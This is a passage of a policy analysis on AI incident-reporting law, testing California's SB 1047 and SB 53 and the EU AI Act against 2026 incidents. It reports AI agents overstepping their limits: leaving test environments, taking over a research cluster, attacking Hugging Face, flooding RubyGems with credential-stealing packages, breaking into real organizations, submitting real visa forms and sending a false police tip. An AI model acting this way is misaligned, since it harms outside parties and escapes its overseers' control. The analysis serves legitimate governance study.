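July 23 is the safest estimate of the reporting deadline. By July 20 OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked an outside company, which was enough to support a reasonable belief that every part of the definition was met. The Attorney General could have argued for July 22, reasoning that agents controlling one of OpenAI's own research clusters were already a serious danger and that OpenAI should have inferred the rest from Hugging Face's announcement three days earlier.

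On either date, SB 1047 would not have made the news public any sooner, because OpenAI announced it on July 21, before the deadline. The company's blog post was not a report to the Attorney General, but it could have sent the same text to that office. If SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline would have been August 4.

The earlier dates are less likely but would have mattered more, because a report due on July 8 would have reached the state one day before the agents began the attacks that led them to Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

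Its staff's misunderstanding of those signs would not have excused OpenAI, because the trigger depended on the facts they had learned, not on their conclusions. But one team knew in May about the forbidden internet access, and another knew in July about the outage and the exposed credentials. Even if a court had combined what the two teams knew, the facts pointed to misbehaving agents inside OpenAI's network and did not show an attack on anyone else, which is weak support for a belief that the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage had risen.

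The answer could change if OpenAI knew more in May than it has disclosed. According to Mission Local, Reuters later connected the company to an incident that month in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. A developer that knew its agents had reached the internet and taken over someone's site would have had much more reason to report. The outside investigators could not determine what the company knew in May, because the 18 days of activity they could study began on June 26.

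An early report might not have protected Hugging Face. SB 1047 did not require the Attorney General to warn anyone, and on July 8 nobody could have known which company the agents would attack.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 logs of its cybersecurity tests. On July 30 it announced three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described them at the August 10 hearing. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but an outside firm that ran the tests had left a connection open. The organizations had names very similar to those of the invented targets, and Claude used basic techniques to get in.

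SB 1047 would have applied less clearly here. Guru said that one of the models was not a frontier model, so that case may not have involved a covered model. In the other cases, Claude's behavior was closer to what the user had requested, because it attacked what the instructions described or something with nearly the same name. Anthropic could have said that the mistake about the target was its own and that Claude carried out the request. A critic could reply that no one had asked for an attack on a real organization, and Guru acknowledged that Claude had realized it was online.

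The open connection was a failure of a technical control, though a simpler one than OpenAI's, since Claude did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic's duty to report would probably have depended on the risk test. Three break-ins by basic methods, with no customer data affected, are weak evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe, so Anthropic would have had a good argument for not reporting them. That argument would have failed if one of the organizations had been, for example, a water company whose controls Claude could have changed.

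These cases also show a limit of the 72-hour rule. The logs had recorded the intrusions, but the 72 hours would not have started until someone read them, and Anthropic checked them only because of what had happened at OpenAI. If its reviewers found a reportable case before July 27, the deadline would have passed before the public announcement on July 30.

A later disclosure is easier to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that no one had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it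 public in October.

This was autonomous behavior that no user had requested, more clearly so than in either of the hacking cases. But SB 1047 would almost certainly not have required a report, because 20 incomplete forms did not increase the risk of a critical harm. At most, the episode revealed a worrying tendency that the model already had.

Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a "control incident" under voluntary federal guidance from October 2026. The guidance covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. SB 1047 similarly covered autonomous behavior, but its risk test would have excluded cases like this one.

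The same goes for a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The tip could have caused real trouble for someone, but it had no apparent connection to a critical harm. Even if it had, the 72 hours would have started in September, not July.

### Ten incidents and the criteria that miss them

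Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of this kind in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response, drawing on existing AI laws and on reporting systems in fields such as public health and finance. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking of each whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

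An incident could lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
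| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly does not warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
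| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI-made fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network of websites plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images per hour, and no single image would have met the severity threshold. Gomez and colleagues caught these cases only because one of their criteria groups incidents that share a cause.

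The study is better evidence about how to design criteria than about any particular law. The researchers tested their own framework on ten incidents they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some differently. But they also compared the results with the wording of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act as of April 2026, and identified four design patterns that cause laws to miss incidents. SB 1047 avoided the first but shared the other three.

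The first pattern is to require proof of harm, but a developer usually can't see the harm once someone else has its model. Gomez and colleagues criticize SB 53 for covering a theft of weights only if "death, bodily injury, or property damage" follows. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty is even narrower, so the criticism applies to it more strongly.

The second pattern is to assess each incident alone. SB 1047 told developers to report "each" incident and had no rule for adding up small ones. European financial regulation, by contrast, requires firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause. Under SB 1047, a developer that saw a hundred minor escapes from its sandboxes could have concluded that it had nothing to report if none of them noticeably raised the risk of a critical harm on its own.

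The third pattern is a legal threshold that no one can test in practice. The researchers' main example is a clause in the EU's law about infringements of fundamental rights, but SB 1047's phrase "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" has the same defect. The Hugging Face breach is about as well documented as any AI incident, yet people can still dispute whether it increased that risk. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, by contrast, are easy to apply but exclude moderately serious events.

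The fourth pattern is to treat a continuing condition as an event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such a problem has no single starting moment from which to count a reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method that banks use for fraud, in which they track the normal rate of losses and raise an alarm when it exceeds a set limit. SB 1047's drafters had thefts, escapes and attacks in mind, and the bill would very likely not have required a report about these users.

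## How wide and how fast a reporting duty should be

By early December 2026 California had not yet changed SB 53 in response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state on August 21 to strengthen SB 53. In September Newsom ordered agencies to recommend updates. The governor's office announced their recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, with "full incident reporting" among the aims, according to *What they are saying* (2026), a page of reactions that the governor's office compiled.

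Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, called the state's reporting proposals "very close to what I would've recommended", but added that a lot would depend on the bill's wording. LawAI's own detailed published amendments therefore give a rough idea of where California may be heading.

### Actual harm or increased risk

SB 53 makes most incidents reportable only after someone has died or been injured, whereas SB 1047 required only an increase in risk. One reason to wait for harm is to limit the number of reports. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and they cite an estimate as high as 300 near misses for every harmful event. An office that received all of them could overlook the few that mattered. California's working group shared this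 concern in 2025 when it advised the state to start with narrow criteria. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and they include how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early.

A requirement that harm actually occurred is also easier to apply, since almost any software fault "could have caused harm" under unlikely enough circumstances. A developer who could be fined for guessing wrong might report everything, or hire lawyers to argue that its incidents don't qualify.

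On the other hand, a state that requires reports only of injuries can learn little until someone is hurt. In hospital studies that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of safety events hurt nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused serious injury. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a rule that required an injury would miss about four in five of them. There is no strong reason to expect the same proportions, but in 2026 AI agents broke into several companies without hurting anyone, and SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach.

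GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government testers, and companies that rogue agents had breached. A state that relies on those channels learns only of incidents that someone chose to publish.

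The volume argument is weaker if the law sets a sensible minimum severity for reportable incidents. A duty to report break-ins at real organizations would have produced at most three reports from the roughly 141,000 test logs that Anthropic searched. A duty that also covered much less serious events, such as an agent opening a file it should have left alone, might well produce thousands.

LawAI's answer to the vagueness argument is to list events that a developer can observe. Its amendments would make each of these reportable whether or not any harm followed:

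- unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, or their modification or removal;
- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

This would restore SB 1047's coverage of stolen weights and escaped agents. It would also be broader than SB 1047, because a developer would no longer have to determine whether the event "demonstrably" made a catastrophe more likely.

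The item on controls is too broad, though. It has no minimum severity, so an agent that ignored a minor restriction during a programming task would trigger the same duty as one that escaped onto the internet. The state could ask for individual reports when an important control fails and periodic totals of other failures. LawAI already wants large developers to send Cal OES quarterly risk reports, and the totals would fit well there.

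LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. It argues, correctly, that a test based on the developer's opinion can be broad without creating legal uncertainty. But under that test, a complacent developer would have less to report than a worried one. SB 1047's reasonable belief trigger depended on the facts a developer knew, which gave complacent staff less of an excuse. LawAI would address part of the problem by requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a developer couldn't avoid the duty by not looking.

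OpenAI proposed a much narrower definition. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights or the agents' takeover of one of its research clusters. The word "could" might extend coverage to some near misses, but only those that threatened an outsider's confidential information. The proposal would restore a small part of SB 1047's coverage. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session, and LawAI's later amendments still treat the harm thresholds as current law.

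The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 is wider on this point, since it includes failures of control that affect nobody outside the company.

The EU's AI Act suggests that an unclear definition can be as much of a problem as a narrow one. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their harmful results. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count.

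The European Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts including Yoshua Bengio, takes the same approach. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. Two incidents at one company can't prove that, but a list of observable events would have left less doubt about whether the RubyGems incident had to be reported.

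Any fixed list will also become outdated. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES add categories by regulation, as the working group had suggested in 2025. SB 1047 gave no agency that power, so if a new kind of incident had fitted none of its four routes, developers would not have had to report it until the legislature amended the law.

### Released models or internal ones

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limits the reporting duty to released models, but SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations excludes small but capable models and may exclude larger ones that have not yet reached it in training.

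OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, welcomed that part of the request. According to The Next Web, he wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to have OpenAI make the point. GovAI also recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

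The main argument for applying the duty before release is that outsiders are unlikely to notice a failure in a model that only its developer uses. A duty that began at release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers can reasonably answer that tests exist to provoke bad behavior. A company that has to report every failure to the state may choose gentler tests and so learn less about its own models. It may also have to describe an unreleased product to officials who could pass the information on.

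The first of these objections is a good reason to exempt what a model does inside a test, but not what it does outside it. If researchers tell a model to attack an imitation company and it does, they learn from the result and the state doesn't need a report. If the model leaves the test environment and attacks a real company, the purpose of the test makes no difference to that company. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction for deception, excluding only evaluations designed to elicit it. Keeping reports confidential would answer much of the objection about unreleased products.

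LawAI would go further and attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its general-purpose models of any size, whether released, internal or still in training. LawAI expects more efficient training methods to produce models below the 10^26 threshold that are more capable than today's best.

That would make the duty broader than SB 1047's, which covered only models above the bill's size and cost thresholds. It would also partly answer Newsom's 2024 objection that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, but a company that had never trained a frontier model would still not have to report anything.

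The EU's rules are weaker here. The AI Act essentially applies to models placed on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models in development or internal use. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved alongside the research model, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a report then had to cover the research model too. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything to the EU. LawAI suggests extending the duty to purely internal models when an incident has a substantial impact within the EU, though it doubts that the Act's current text supports this.

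In its November recommendations, the California governor's office addresses incidents and also proposes independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. This would go well beyond SB 1047, which relied on the developer's own tests and a yearly outside audit. Continuous verification could also uncover incidents that the developer had failed to recognize or decided not to report.

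### One deadline or several

SB 1047 set a single 72-hour limit, and SB 53 allows 15 days except in emergencies. The EU's code of practice sets the deadline by the type of harm the model has led to.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks | Within 5 days |
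| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the event, as the policy organization ALLAI notes about infrastructure incidents in *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

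A company has twice as long to report a death as a computer break-in, probably because harm from a break-in can spread to new victims faster. An intruder who has stolen a model's weights may already be using them. It may also take careful investigation to tell whether a model contributed to a death.

SB 1047's three-day deadline falls between the EU's two shortest, which give a developer two days to report that its model disrupted a power grid and five days to report that it lost the model's weights. If OpenAI became aware of the Hugging Face breach on July 20, the EU's five-day period ended on July 25. That was two days after the most likely deadline under SB 1047 and ten days before the deadline under SB 53, had SB 53 applied.

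OpenAI's notification to the EU is not strong evidence that the European deadlines work. The company had already made the news public on July 21, so it had little to gain by keeping it from regulators. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models also did not begin until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A single deadline is easier to follow, especially at night or over a weekend. Staff don't have to classify an incident to know how long they have, or work out a new deadline if the classification changes. For example, a theft of model weights might move from the five-day class to the two-day class if the thief used the model against a water system. But a single limit is bound to be too slow for some emergencies or too fast for some investigations, and SB 1047's 72 hours would have been both.

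The argument for California's 15-day deadline is that it allows more accurate reports, and industry groups were probably right that complicated incidents can take even longer to understand. That supports a late deadline for the full account, but it does little to justify keeping the state uninformed until then.

A brief early notice followed by a full report avoids most of this conflict. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity works this way, with a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Under the EU's code of practice for AI, companies must follow their first report with updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

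In the earlier example of the stolen weights, the developer learns a day after its first report is due that the thief has a usable copy. Under the EU's schedule, the developer could wait up to four weeks to report this, which is too long when the danger has changed so much. A rule that LawAI proposed for quarterly risk reports would work better here. It would require large developers to update Cal OES within 24 hours whenever a risk substantially exceeded the level they had last reported.

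Some early notices will be false alarms, and a company that tells the state about a theft that never happened may worry about its reputation and share price. A law could reduce this worry by keeping first notices confidential and not penalizing honest mistakes in them.

Restoring SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would speed up California's first notice. Requiring updates and a final report would go beyond the bill, which required neither. The choice between two, three and five days matters less than either change and is mostly a matter of judgment, because AI reporting duties are too new to have produced much evidence about the best deadline.

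### What should happen after a report

A prompt report is of little use if it contains almost no information. The EU's code calls for much more than either California text, including the harm caused, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, any corrective measures and a root cause analysis. A developer could not supply all of that within two days, so a list this demanding makes sense only if the developer can complete it in a later report.

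Investigators also need evidence that goes back far enough, which was a problem for the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face incident. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and LawAI would have them keep evidence of an incident for five years. Storing logs from thousands of agents costs money, and the logs may contain customers' private information, so a rule to keep every log would be hard to defend. But the duty to preserve logs has to begin before anyone knows of an incident, because a company can't keep logs it has already deleted. SB 1047 had no rule on preserving evidence of incidents.

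GovAI also calls for more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to identify whose agent carried out an action. If Hugging Face had been able to tell immediately that the agents attacking it were OpenAI's, OpenAI would have learned the decisive facts sooner, and any reporting period triggered by its knowledge would have started earlier. SB 1047 did not address agent attribution.

#### Independent investigation

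Under SB 53, the developer investigates itself and decides how much of its findings to report. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In 2024, before the 2026 incidents, the Georgetown University research center CSET proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, along with a system that combined compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

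LawAI would have Cal OES investigate incidents. The office could compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. These powers would be an addition to SB 1047, which would have left the Attorney General to rely on existing general powers.

An emergency office would find it hard to hire people who can read the records of hundreds of agents and tell a clever workaround from a dangerous one, because AI companies pay such people very well. A developer might also worry that giving outsiders access to its systems would create another way for secrets to leak. These are good reasons to limit full investigations to serious cases, but weaker reasons to leave every investigation to the company whose model failed, particularly when that company can decide which questions outsiders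 may examine, as OpenAI did.

California's recommendations seem to take a similar view. In the governor's collection of reactions, Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, says they call for evaluators who work inside AI companies and for state authority to require corrective action. Such evaluators would already know the company's systems when something went wrong. The state also proposes the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down but gave the recipient of an incident report no special power to order a shutdown.

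#### Protection for companies that report

Wei and Heim found that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. Learning depends on people being candid about their mistakes, which is harder when those mistakes can be used against them. If companies report voluntarily to a regulator that can fine them for what they disclose, many will keep quiet. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

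Aviation has gone furthest in this direction. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, including pilots and air traffic controllers. Its systems capture an estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But hitting a bird is seldom anyone's fault, and a developer whose agent has broken into another company has much more to lose by reporting the incident.

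GovAI therefore recommends testing safe harbors for companies that report, an idea California's working group also raised in 2025. The EU offers a weaker assurance. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still penalize the conduct the report describes.

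Critics could fairly object that a broad safe harbor would let a careless company gain immunity just by emailing a report. A narrower safe harbor could stop the state from using the report itself as evidence, but still let it prove the same facts in other ways and punish companies that conceal incidents. SB 1047 offered no such protection.

Penalties also need to cover companies that might not report incidents. SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The November recommendations would apparently change that. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, supports classifying a company that spends heavily on AI research as a "large" developer, whatever its revenue. A well-funded startup with a frontier model and few customers could then be fined for hiding an incident, as it could have been under SB 1047.

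#### Lessons for other developers

SB 53 gives Cal OES no clear authority to warn one AI company about a weakness that an attacker has just exploited at another. LawAI proposes letting the office send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability, share reports with agencies in other states under equivalent confidentiality rules, and quickly publish anonymized findings in urgent cases. GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and have someone check that they did.

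Both proposals go beyond SB 1047, which did not require the Attorney General to do anything with a report. Competitors may resent having to help one another, and an alert that described a weakness in detail could reach an attacker. A short confidential warning that named the weakness but not the company would reduce that risk. It might also have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic and Meta found incidents of their own only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

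### A federal rule in place of the states' rules

Congress could settle all of these questions nationally and prevent California from answering them differently. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The bill's stated aim is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Such a standard would displace the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois.

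The case for requiring one report to a single national agency is reasonable. The same few companies operate in every state, and a national agency could see patterns that a state office would miss. A company would also not have to work out several deadlines while trying to stop an attack.

Federal law could offer companies a single form without preempting, or overriding, state law. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A federal law that preempted state rules could replace them with weaker ones, and states could not then require reports of near misses or set a shorter deadline. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did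 too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

OpenAI wants to reach a national standard by another path, which it calls "reverse federalism". States would adopt compatible rules first, and Congress would eventually turn them into federal law. This would leave California free to experiment for now, but it would give OpenAI a reason to keep each state's rules close to those it already accepts.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Becerra hopes to begin strengthening California's law at about the same time.
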